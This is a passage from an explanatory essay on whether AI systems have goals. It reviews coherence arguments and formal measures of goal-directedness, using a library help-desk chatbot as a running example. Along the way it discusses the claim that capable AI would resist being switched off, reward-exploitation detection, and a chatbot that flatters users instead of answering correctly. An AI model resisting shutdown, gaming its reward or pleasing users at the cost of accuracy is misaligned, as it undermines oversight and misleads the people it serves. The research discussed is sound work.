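Shah concludes that we can't infer a goal from the fact that a system maximises some utility function. His examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. All three maximise a utility function, but none is goal-directed in the ordinary sense. Some systems could still have goals, just as some buildings are tall even though every building has a height. Shah expects that a system that contains an explicit utility function and maximises it would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write out has to be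 fairly simple.

### Paying to go in circles

Shah was responding to coherence arguments, which try to show that a capable agent must maximise expected utility because it would otherwise waste things it values. Yudkowsky (2019) gives an example from Steve Omohundro in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will pay for one taxi after another and end up where she began. Her strategy is dominated, meaning another available strategy would have been better by her own standards. Any consistent ranking of the three cities would have saved her the money.

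Some people in AI safety took the argument further and argued that a very capable AI system won't choose dominated strategies, so it will maximise expected utility, and so it will pursue some goal relentlessly and resist being switched off. Shah's construction shows that maximising expected utility doesn't imply this behaviour, since even the twitching robot maximises expected utility.

The traveller wastes money only if her utility depends on outcomes, such as which city she is in and how much money she has. If it depends on whole histories, she may like round trips. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives an everyday example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Someone who flies to Paris and later flies home has paid twice to end up where she started, and nobody thinks the airline has tricked her.

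The claim that a system maximises some utility function can become informative if we allow only utilities over outcomes. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) does this for a world in which the current state and action determine the next state, and only the state at a final time has value. But this restriction is an extra assumption, and it excludes some sensible goals. For example, a reader who wants to read a trilogy in order cares about the history, because he will have read the same three books in any order.

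### Whether the goal makes prediction easier

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but thinks it leaves out the connection between utility functions and goals. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility.

"Best" can mean easiest for a particular observer, as when people predict a chess program by asking which move would help it win. It can also mean shortest. A computer program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the whole world and works out which action maximises the twitching robot's utility, and it predicts the robot just as well.

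In a comment on Fernandez's essay, Shah objected that the first version can't show that a system is dangerous, because it also covers harmless systems. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best by treating them as pursuing goals, but they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. The objection has less force against the second version, because the length of the shortest program doesn't depend on the observer. Switching programming languages does change that length, but only by up to a fixed number of bits.

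That fixed number can matter when there is little behaviour to predict. The goal of answering correctly shortened the description of the librarian's behaviour by about 1,400 bits, and a program that translates between two programming languages can easily be longer than that. The goal must also be compared with other short descriptions, such as "finds the relevant rule and prints it". Still, Fernandez's criterion excludes the trivial utility function, which is as long as the log, and several formal measures of agency also favour short goal descriptions.

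### Pressure toward coherence

Grace argues that even if Shah is right that coherence arguments don't logically rule out any behaviour, they can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely. She also argues that a system can look coherent without being so, because an observer can always invent preferences that fit its behaviour, while its real preferences may conflict with one another.

Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these preferences differently from one choice to the next, it wastes money by its own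 standards. This gives both the assistant and its makers a reason to change it. Grace expects such a change to leave the assistant with much the same preferences but fewer conflicts between them, so that it pursues them more effectively. It would be unlikely to end up like the twitching robot.

Shah answered that he had been arguing against a different idea, that a system must care about things because it is intelligent. He questioned whether GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, cared about anything. Grace then distinguished between weakly having goals, which means having some drive toward something at least sometimes, and strongly having goals, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. They agreed that coherence pressure could move a system from weak goals to strong ones, although they didn't know how powerful it was, and that showing a system has weak goals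 at all takes a different argument. Shah's original title had added to the confusion by using "imply". Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, suggested "entail" because people often use "imply" for things that are only probable.

Grace later listed the conditions for this pressure to change a system from within, in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). The system has to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to make it a priority, want to become coherent because of that loss, and be able to change its own preferences. The help-desk chatbot fails the last condition because its weights are frozen, so any pressure would have to work through people. For example, the library might complain that the chatbot contradicts itself about fines, and the developer might train a new version. Grace thinks it is less clear in such cases that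 coherence adds anything to the makers' wish for a system that does what they want.

Richard Ngo doubts that the idea of a coherent maximiser is clear enough to apply to real systems. In 2019 he argued that a series of choices can never prove a system incoherent, because the system never faces exactly the same choice twice. If the chatbot tells a borrower that he owes nothing and then, when he asks again, that he owes a fine, the second reply follows a longer history, so it is a different choice. Grace appeals to internal preferences to avoid this problem, but Ngo replied that she hadn't explained what such preferences were without relying on behaviour.

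Ngo compared utility to health points in games, where characters die when their points run out. People also die if they suffer enough damage, but that doesn't make health points a well-defined property of people. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a points system could be very useful to doctors deciding whom to treat first. Ngo accepted this, but said that a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would probably misunderstand how livers work. If he is right, a utility function might be a useful summary of which replies a chatbot tends to give, but it would be a poor guide to what inside the network produces them.

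### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks coherence arguments at an earlier step. These arguments usually rely on supposed theorems that an agent will be liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley (2023) examined the cited theorems in *There are no coherence theorems* and found that none of them shows this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it doesn't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes two of those axioms.

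One of those two is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley describes someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, who prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

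Her preferences allow her to give up the egg and a dollar for the album, and then give up the album for the egg alone, which would leave her a dollar poorer. But they don't force her to make both trades. She can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Thornley argues that this rule protects her from being exploited through any such series of trades. He also proves that it never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and that she knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead.

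Thornley says that some agents can't be represented as maximising expected utility, while Shah says that every policy maximises some utility function. These claims are compatible because Thornley starts from an agent's preferences over all possible gambles, including those it will never face, whereas Shah starts from what a system does. If the woman keeps her album, Shah's function assigns a point to keeping it but doesn't represent the gap in her preferences. Her rule also depends on memory, so the help-desk chatbot could follow it within one conversation but couldn't apply it to options it had turned down in an earlier one.

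### Where caring about outcomes comes from

More recently, in the comments on Shah's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the construction misses the point of coherence arguments. He imagined an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and that loses three cents to a trader each time it completes the cycle of trades. This behaviour would maximise utility if the agent had a strong enough preference for histories with circular trades. But reinforcement learning usually grades later outcomes, so it penalises strategies that go in circles. Yudkowsky therefore expects it to remove such preferences.

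Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first must give a reason to think that a system cares about outcomes, and the second shows how a very competent system that cares about outcomes would behave. Shah's point was that the second part depends on the first. The commenter agreed that reinforcement learning on long tasks with checkable results can supply the first part, and that developers already train models this way. But the first part is then a claim about training, which no coherence theorem can establish.

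To show how much depends on the premise, the same commenter imagined a pretend stock market for teenagers who don't care about ending up with play money. They only want the prices to show numbers they find funny, so they pass up obvious profits. A third participant answered that these players would soon run out of money and players who trade coherently would come to dominate the market. That may be true, but it depends on another fact about the environment, which is that players who lose money also lose influence over prices.

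The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that a formal model of how an advanced AI system makes decisions sometimes matters less than what goals, if any, the system is likely to develop. Yudkowsky's argument for the premise may not apply to the help-desk chatbot, because if human raters scored its replies one at a time, nothing a borrower did afterwards affected the score.

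### Outcomes for a system that returns text

Saying that a chatbot cares about outcomes requires specifying what its outcomes are. The reply is the nearest candidate, but a function that assigns a number to each reply, given the conversation so far, has the same form as U(h, a) and can fit any behaviour. Using the finished transcript as the outcome has the same problem, because a transcript is a history.

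More distant outcomes include what a borrower believes after reading the reply, whether he pays his fine, and whether he returns the book. If we attribute a goal of this kind to the chatbot, our predictions can fail, because the best reply depends on how replies affect the outcome. Suppose the librarian adds a note to the chatbot's hidden instructions saying that borrowers who learn about a fine from the chatbot tend to keep their books, while those it refers to the staff tend to return them. A chatbot that aims to get books back should now refer the second borrower to the staff, while one that aims to answer correctly should still tell him about the fine.

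The chatbot never finds out whether the book comes back, but people also have aims whose results they won't live to see. A bigger difficulty is that the chatbot might start referring borrowers to the staff just because the note mentions the staff. The librarian could check this by telling the chatbot in a second note that referrals make borrowers keep their books. A chatbot that only reacts to the mention of staff would refer borrowers after either note, while one that aims to get books back would do so only after the first.

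## Formal tests for telling an agent from a device

The librarian can use her two notes to test whether the chatbot has one suspected goal, getting books back. But she can't tell how strongly a whole record of replies supports one goal over another, or over a description that mentions no goal. For every possible record, there is some utility function that fits it, so fit alone doesn't show that the chatbot has a particular goal. Researchers have therefore built tests that compare a goal with another explanation of the same behaviour, which is a mechanical rule in one test and pure chance in another.

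### Weighing two kinds of description

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's contrast between the physical and the intentional stance into a calculation. Any system can be described either as a device, by stating directly which outputs follow which inputs, or as an agent, by stating which function it optimises. The calculation gives the probability that an observer should assign to each description after watching the system.

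The observer starts with a list of possible devices. Each device d is a rule that assigns probabilities to the outputs after any history, so it has the same form as a policy. She gives each rule a weight w(d), with all the weights adding up to one, and takes the weighted average of the probabilities that the rules assign to what the system did:

M(device) = Σ w(d) × P(outputs | inputs, d)

Then she lists possible goals. For each utility function u, she works out the best actions and assumes that an agent with this goal usually takes one of them, but errs with some probability ε. She doesn't know how error-prone the agent is, so she averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. This gives a second weighted average:

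M(agent) = Σ w(u) × P(outputs | inputs, u)

Finally, she gives the two kinds of description an equal prior probability of one half and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The halves cancel, leaving:

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

Suppose the observed behaviour has an average probability of 3 in 1,000 under the goals on her list and 1 in 1,000 under the devices. The probability that the system is an agent is then 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

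The weights keep trivial goals from winning. In the most general version of the method, a description that takes L bits to write down has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so every extra bit halves it. A utility function that merely lists the chatbot's replies therefore gets almost no weight. This weighting matters because every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some combination of a goal and a supposed environment. Simon McGregor, one of the method's inventors, later proved this with timorl and Virgo in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024). They call the result a kind of "no-go theorem" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour, and they name the Bayesian test as an approach that has to overcome it. Their own framework identifies which goals and beliefs are consistent with a policy, but it doesn't rank them.

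Weighting by length also causes a difficulty on the device side. A device can be any computer program, including one that contains a general planner and a goal, so the device description of an agent exceeds the agent description by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider weights that also penalise long computations, which would count against such programs. But these weights would penalise planning in devices and not in agents, so everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal.

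### A triangle among balloons

The experiments used much shorter lists of possible devices and agents. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices react only to the triangle's last move and what is in the cell ahead. There are 24 combinations of these, so there are about 10¹⁴ rules that assign one move to each combination. Each possible agent aims to reach one particular balloon, so there are four possible goals.

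The researchers steered the triangle along various paths and calculated how well each kind of description predicted its moves. The scores below are the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so lower is better and a difference of one point means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
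| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The straight path favours the agent description by odds of about 940 to 1. The wasteful path to the blue balloon favours it by almost 100,000 to 1, despite the 30 unnecessary steps. That balloon is hard to reach, so a system that only reacts to walls would be unlikely to end up there.

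Other results depend heavily on which descriptions the researchers included. The triangle that seems to change its mind counts as an agent only because they added a version of the agent description in which goals can switch. Without it, the agent score was 92.1 and the device description scored better. An observer might also say that the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues think this description is less appealing once we have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They may be right, but they didn't compare the two descriptions in their calculation, because avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals.

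The 92% for the random path means only that the devices on the list explain it better than the agents do, not that any device explains it well. Giving each move a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than either description.

### Reactive systems that play to win

Before describing their experiments, Orseau and colleagues informally discuss some familiar objects. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground does, because such a desire wouldn't explain the stone's curved path. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. Their most important example for language models is part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

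AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with several neural networks. One of these, the policy network, takes a board position and gives a probability for each move. It plays Go at a high level even without the search. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the description "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues conclude that a system may "strongly invite the intentional stance even if it is entirely reactive".

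*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a similar case, the chess network BT4, which is of the same general type as most language models. BT4 reaches grandmaster level with its policy network alone, choosing each move in a single pass without search. Playing this way, it won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

These networks have fixed input-output behaviour, just as the help-desk chatbot does. If a goal describes them better than a rule does, then a language model's frozen weights can't by themselves make it a device. But comparing a short goal with a long list of weights ignores the computation, possibly a great deal of it, that an observer needs to find good moves herself before she can predict a move from the goal of winning. A person who can't play Go would learn little about the next move from knowing the goal. The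 AlphaGo example is also only informal, since the researchers ran their calculation on the triangle and not on a Go program.

### Prediction compared with chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices. The comparison does not include devices. In the paper's example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese that is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. MEG measures how goal-directed this behaviour is with respect to a utility function that gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

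The hypothesis that the mouse optimises this function has to allow for mistakes, or a single wrong turn would refute it. For every level of success that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. Randomness here means entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a choice is. For a single decision, these policies all have the form:

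p(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′))

Here U(a) is the expected utility of action a, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. Language models use the same formula to turn scores into probabilities, with the scores in place of utilities and one divided by the temperature in place of β. When β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. As β rises, it goes to the cheese more reliably. When β is negative, it tends to avoid the cheese.

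MEG takes the value of β that predicts the system best. It then compares the average logarithm of the predicted probabilities with the result of guessing uniformly among n actions:

MEG = average of ln p(a) − ln(1/n)

The average runs over what the system actually does, and if there are several decisions in a row, their contributions add up. For the mouse, the best β is ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8 for going towards the cheese. The calculation is then:

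- Prediction from the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- Prediction from chance: ln(1/2) = −0.69
- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that such a mouse could be given a negative score, but they keep the simpler version. Doubling every utility does not change MEG, because the best β halves.

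"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also proves that nothing can be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. If the mouse's choice has no influence on whether it gets cheese, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that utility is to choose uniformly, so assuming the mouse wants cheese predicts its choice no better than chance, and MEG is 0. The help-desk chatbot likewise scores 0 for the goal of making the sun shine.

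The researchers tested the measure on a simulated agent that has to cross a grid along the edge of a cliff while a wind sometimes blows it towards the drop. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score for pursuing the actual reward fell from 2.4 to almost nothing. In another experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to three, and the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8. More policies now did well, so doing well was weaker evidence of aiming at the target. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal than the real one described its behaviour better.

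### Scoring the help desk

The same arithmetic applies to the library chatbot. Suppose it gives the reply that pleases the user with probability 0.7 and each of the three other replies with probability 0.1. When the correct reply is also the pleasing one, as with the question about renewals, suppose the software adds a wrong and unwelcome reply so that there are still four. Under each candidate goal, the reply that serves the goal has a utility of 1 and the others have a utility of 0.

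On the renewal questions, "please the user" and "answer correctly" favour the same reply. With β = ln 7, both predict it with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1, which matches the chatbot's policy exactly:

- Prediction from either goal: 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 = −0.94
- Prediction from chance: ln(1/4) = −1.39
- MEG for either goal: 0.45

Now suppose the two replies differ on half of the questions, as they do for the borrower with the late book. The chatbot still gives the pleasing reply 70% of the time, so "please the user" still scores 0.45. It gives the correct reply 70% of the time on one half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average of 40%. Since a single β has to cover all the questions, the best that "answer correctly" can do is to predict the correct reply with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.2:

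- Prediction from "answer correctly": 0.4 × ln 0.4 + 0.6 × ln 0.2 = −1.33
- Prediction from chance: −1.39
- MEG for "answer correctly": 0.05

We can tell which goal the system has only from inputs where the candidate goals would lead to different responses, which here are the questions from borrowers with fines.

The librarian should also check which way a goal points, because a positive score can mean that a system avoids something. If the chatbot answered exactly 25% of the questions correctly, which is the rate expected by chance, "answer correctly" would score 0. If it answered every question incorrectly, the score would rise again to 0.07, because the chatbot would be correct less often than chance.

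*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about the rewards that training may have instilled in a language model. Two reward functions can produce identical outputs during training but favour very different behaviour once conditions change. The paper recommends finding all the reward functions that fit the observations, so that developers can bound the probability of harmful actions in new conditions. For the library, that would mean treating both goals as possible until someone asks about a fine.

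### Beliefs, baselines and the choice of outcome

Knowing a system's goal may still not be enough to predict what it will do. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and aims for the best average outcome. It has learned exactly how patients respond to each treatment. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data equally well. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who knows the system's goal and all its past choices can't tell which treatment it will prefer, because she doesn't know which model it has learned.

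MEG can lead to a related mistake because it calculates the best actions from the actual environment. If the chatbot has the goal of answering correctly but wrongly believes that the library has no fines, its score for "answer correctly" falls each time it tells a late borrower that he owes nothing.

The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If she allows any utility function over the system's own outputs, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. A chatbot that picked one reply to each question at random and always gave that reply would score 1.39, three times as much as the chatbot that pleases people. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces wouldn't be very insightful. The help-desk example avoids this problem by fixing in advance two goals that depend on facts outside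 the text, namely the library's rules and the borrowers' wishes.

Chance may also be too easy a rival for a language model. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens produces gibberish, so almost any hypothesis about fluent text would beat it. *IR³* (2026), a paper on detecting when a model has learned to exploit its reward, uses the model from before fine-tuning as the baseline. It infers a reward for each reply from how much more or less likely the reply has become:

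reward = β × ln(probability after / probability before) + a constant

If the chatbot gave the pleasing reply 40% of the time before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards, this method would infer that fine-tuning rewarded that reply. If the figure was already 70% and the other replies' frequencies haven't changed either, the method would assign all four replies the same reward, although MEG would still be 0.45. MEG concerns what the chatbot now favours, while this method concerns what fine-tuning taught it to favour. *IR³* acknowledges that several reward functions can still lead to the same policy.

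### Looking for goal-directedness inside the network

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) wanted a measure that researchers could compute for large models. They compare three ways of generating a policy. The first chooses actions at random. The second chooses a random reward function and finds a policy that earns nearly as much reward as possible. The third does the same with a sparse reward function, which gives rewards in only a few situations, so doing well usually requires planning far ahead. A policy counts as more goal-directed the more likely it is to come from the more demanding procedure.

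Nobody can list all possible reward functions, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on equal numbers of policies from two of the procedures. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of coming from the more demanding procedure, the policy's goal-directedness score is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% gives a score of 4. In simulated worlds with ten states, policies scored higher if they rarely stayed in one place and passed through states from which they could reach many others.

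To apply the idea to a language model, they fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems in two ways. The dense version received feedback on every token, and the sparse version on one randomly chosen token in each text. A classifier then learned to distinguish the two versions by their activations, the numbers inside a network while it processes text. The classifier also worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems, with an accuracy of over 70% for the dense version. It placed models given feedback on ten tokens between the dense and sparse versions.

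This hardly seems to count as detecting goal-directedness, because both versions of the model learned to predict the next token and differed only in how much feedback they got. The classifier detected that difference in training, and the link from sparse feedback to goals rests on an analogy with sparse rewards in simulated worlds. Even there, the evidence was mixed. In a taxi-driving game, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and their classifiers rated the policy about as goal-directed as before. They present this as evidence against their own method and describe the work as preliminary. The method also wouldn't help the librarian choose between her candidates, because it measures how goal-directed a system is but doesn't identify its goal.

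Another approach examines a system's internal structure. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, asks whether we can consistently interpret the system's internal states as beliefs about things it can't observe directly, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. A system can pass this test even if describing it as an agent doesn't improve predictions of its behavior.

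### Missing cheese and a black hole

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard base several of their objections in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* on variations of the mouse example. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wanders at random does as well at getting cheese as any other mouse, so its behaviour looks optimal. If we replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move, staying still is the best it can do. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every path is an equally good way of reaching the black hole. A definition that counted every optimal system as goal-directed would imply that the first mouse wants the missing cheese, the stone wants cheese, and the last mouse wants to reach the black hole.

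MEG avoids these consequences. In all three cases the system's choices don't affect the outcome, so the goal predicts those choices no better than chance and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this result may resolve the case of the stone, but they are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse's choices lead to different places along the way. The proof still holds there as long as the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, since all policies then have the same expected utility. If the utility instead depends on the mouse's route, the mouse may get a positive score, but for a different goal.

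In reply to the case of the missing cheese, they point out that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in a grid without cheese. They infer that the score shows only that all behaviours are equally directed at the goal, not that the mouse lacks it. That is correct, and it fits MacDermott and colleagues' interpretation of MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system's goals. A hungry mouse would score 0 in an empty grid and 0.69 once someone put cheese in it. Likewise, a chatbot's score for pleasing people is uninformative if all four replies please them equally.

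MEG has no comparable answer to the objection about how finely we specify goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, some ingredient of cheese, or an end to its hunger. Every added detail creates another candidate goal, and all the candidates that predict the same choices get the same score. An experimenter can distinguish some of these candidates by offering the mouse cheddar and mozzarella, just as the librarian separates pleasing from correct replies by asking about fines. But the experimenter has to think of each distinction before testing it, and there are always more to test. The cliff experiment shows that even the designer's description of a target may be broader than the one that fits best.

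How much this matters depends on why someone is ascribing a goal. A librarian who wants to know whether a chatbot will tell late borrowers about their fines doesn't need to know whether it aims to please borrowers or to avoid their complaints, if both goals predict the same replies. If she plans to remove the complaints button, she does need to know, because the two goals may then predict different replies.

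Rajcic and Søgaard add that the usual mathematics assumes a single agent. If two mice want the same cheese and each one's best move depends on what the other will do, the calculation soon becomes too large. They also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal processes. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the raw weights to a separate classifier, which did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. The result counts against reading goals directly from weights, but Xu and Rivera used activations, which may be easier to interpret.

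### What depends on the observer

Because of these objections, Rajcic and Søgaard deny that any such measure is objective. In their view, each one captures only how well a chosen model fits a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that agency itself is relative to the observer's choices. The observer has to decide where the system ends, which variables count as causes of its actions, what distinguishes a meaningful goal from a trivial one, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than of the system.

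The help-desk scores suggest that the two sides are partly talking about different things. The librarian chooses which goals to compare, which questions to ask and what baseline to use, and different choices can produce different scores. Once she has made those choices, the chatbot's policy determines the scores. A colleague who asks only about late books will get 0.45 for "please the user" and 0.07 for "answer correctly", whatever result he would prefer. On those questions, the chatbot gives the correct reply less often than it would by chance.

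## Whether a system with fixed responses can adapt to obstacles

Both the Bayesian test and MEG start from a record of what a system has done. An older approach is to put an obstacle in a system's way and see whether it still reaches the same end. A frozen chatbot could still pass this test, even though no obstacle can change its weights. A thermostat's wiring doesn't change either, but it responds to an open window by leaving the heating on for longer.

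### Feedback, persistence and plasticity

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) explains purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system receives signals about how far it is from a goal and uses them to reduce that distance. One example is a target-seeking torpedo. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

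Rosenblueth and his co-authors argued that not all machines have purposes. A clock runs in an orderly way, but it doesn't move towards any particular final state. Feedback also doesn't guarantee success. A patient with damage to the cerebellum may try to drink from a glass, overcorrect more and more as it nears his mouth, and spill the water.

Later philosophers distinguished two features of goal-directed behaviour. Plasticity means reaching the same end from many starting points or by different routes. Persistence means returning to a course after a disturbance. Richard Braithwaite made plasticity central to his account in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), and Ernest Nagel included both features in his. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) gives the example of a beetle leaving a dung pile. The beetle's behaviour is plastic because it moves away from the pile wherever it starts. It is also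 persistent if the beetle heads away again after someone turns it round.

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock have revived this approach under the name "field theory". They hold that a goal-directed thing always sits inside a larger field that guides it. In McShea's *Recent Research*, the torpedo's field is the sound that spreads from the target ship. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea 2020) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree with at least two partly independent components, so a system may have much of one and little of the other.

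### The marble in the bowl

The standard counterexample is a marble in a bowl. It settles at the bottom wherever someone releases it (plasticity) and returns there after a nudge (persistence), but hardly anyone thinks it aims at the bottom.

Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the marble because they count behaviour as purposeful only if it is active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy. The help-desk chatbot would pass, since its power doesn't come from the borrower's question. But the source of the energy seems to be the wrong test. They also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the air supplies the energy, and a soaring bird may well be looking for food.

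To fix this, Nagel required that the disturbance and the response be independent of each other. An engineer could disconnect a torpedo's rudder from its microphone, and the torpedo would then drift off course without correcting. The marble has nothing to disconnect, because pushing it up the side of the bowl already determines the force that will bring it back. The chatbot also passes this test, because a network with other weights could give any answer to the same message.

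Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, tie goals to the way living things maintain themselves. By that standard the marble has no goals, because it doesn't maintain itself. But the standard also seems to exclude the torpedo, which destroys itself, and the chatbot, whose replies don't keep its server running. Someone could instead accept the marble as a very weak case of goal-directedness, which would fit McShea and Babcock's doubts about a sharp line between systems that can seek things and systems that can't.

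### Where the target lies

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states into a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so despite disturbances. This definition also includes the marble. It applies to the whole physical system, including whatever is being changed, so it doesn't require identifying which part does the optimising.

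One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)². It starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to make this expression smaller. With a step size of 0.05, a guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.39, and approaches 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 2 while the program is running, the next step takes it back to 1.2, and it approaches 1.414 again. By contrast, moving one billiard ball while the others are rolling changes where they all end up, and nothing corrects the change.

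Flint sees the difference as a matter of degree. A ball rolling into a valley will stop at a barrier, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the system with the robot can withstand more kinds of disturbance.

When a chatbot answers one question, it isn't obvious where the target states are. They might be states of the computer in which its memory holds a correct reply. But Flint says a network that identifies faces in images is not an optimising system, and a single pass through a language model seems no different. If someone alters a number in an early layer, the later layers use the altered number, and the network doesn't go back to correct it.

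A chatbot writes a reply in many passes, though, and each pass uses the text so far, so we can disturb a reply as Flint disturbs the guess. Suppose the library lets its chatbot write freely, and an engineer changes the first words of its reply to the borrower whose book is late to "You owe nothing". The chatbot has returned to the target if it goes on to apologise and mention the fine, but not if it tells him not to bring any money. A chatbot could fail this test even if it answers every ordinary question correctly.

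The target states might also lie outside the computer, such as those in which the borrower knows about his fine. The system then has to include the borrower. If he misreads the reply, the chatbot can't correct him unless he writes again.

One reader objected that Flint's definition requires a process that unfolds over time. A program can also find a minimum in one step by calculating where the slope is zero, and this looks like optimisation too. The objection matters for short replies. If the chatbot answers only "yes", an engineer has no half-written reply to disturb, but the answer may serve a goal just as well as a longer one.

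### If actions had different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that doesn't require disturbing the system as it acts. They start from Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. They therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

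In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares and goes left or right. It ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

- Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

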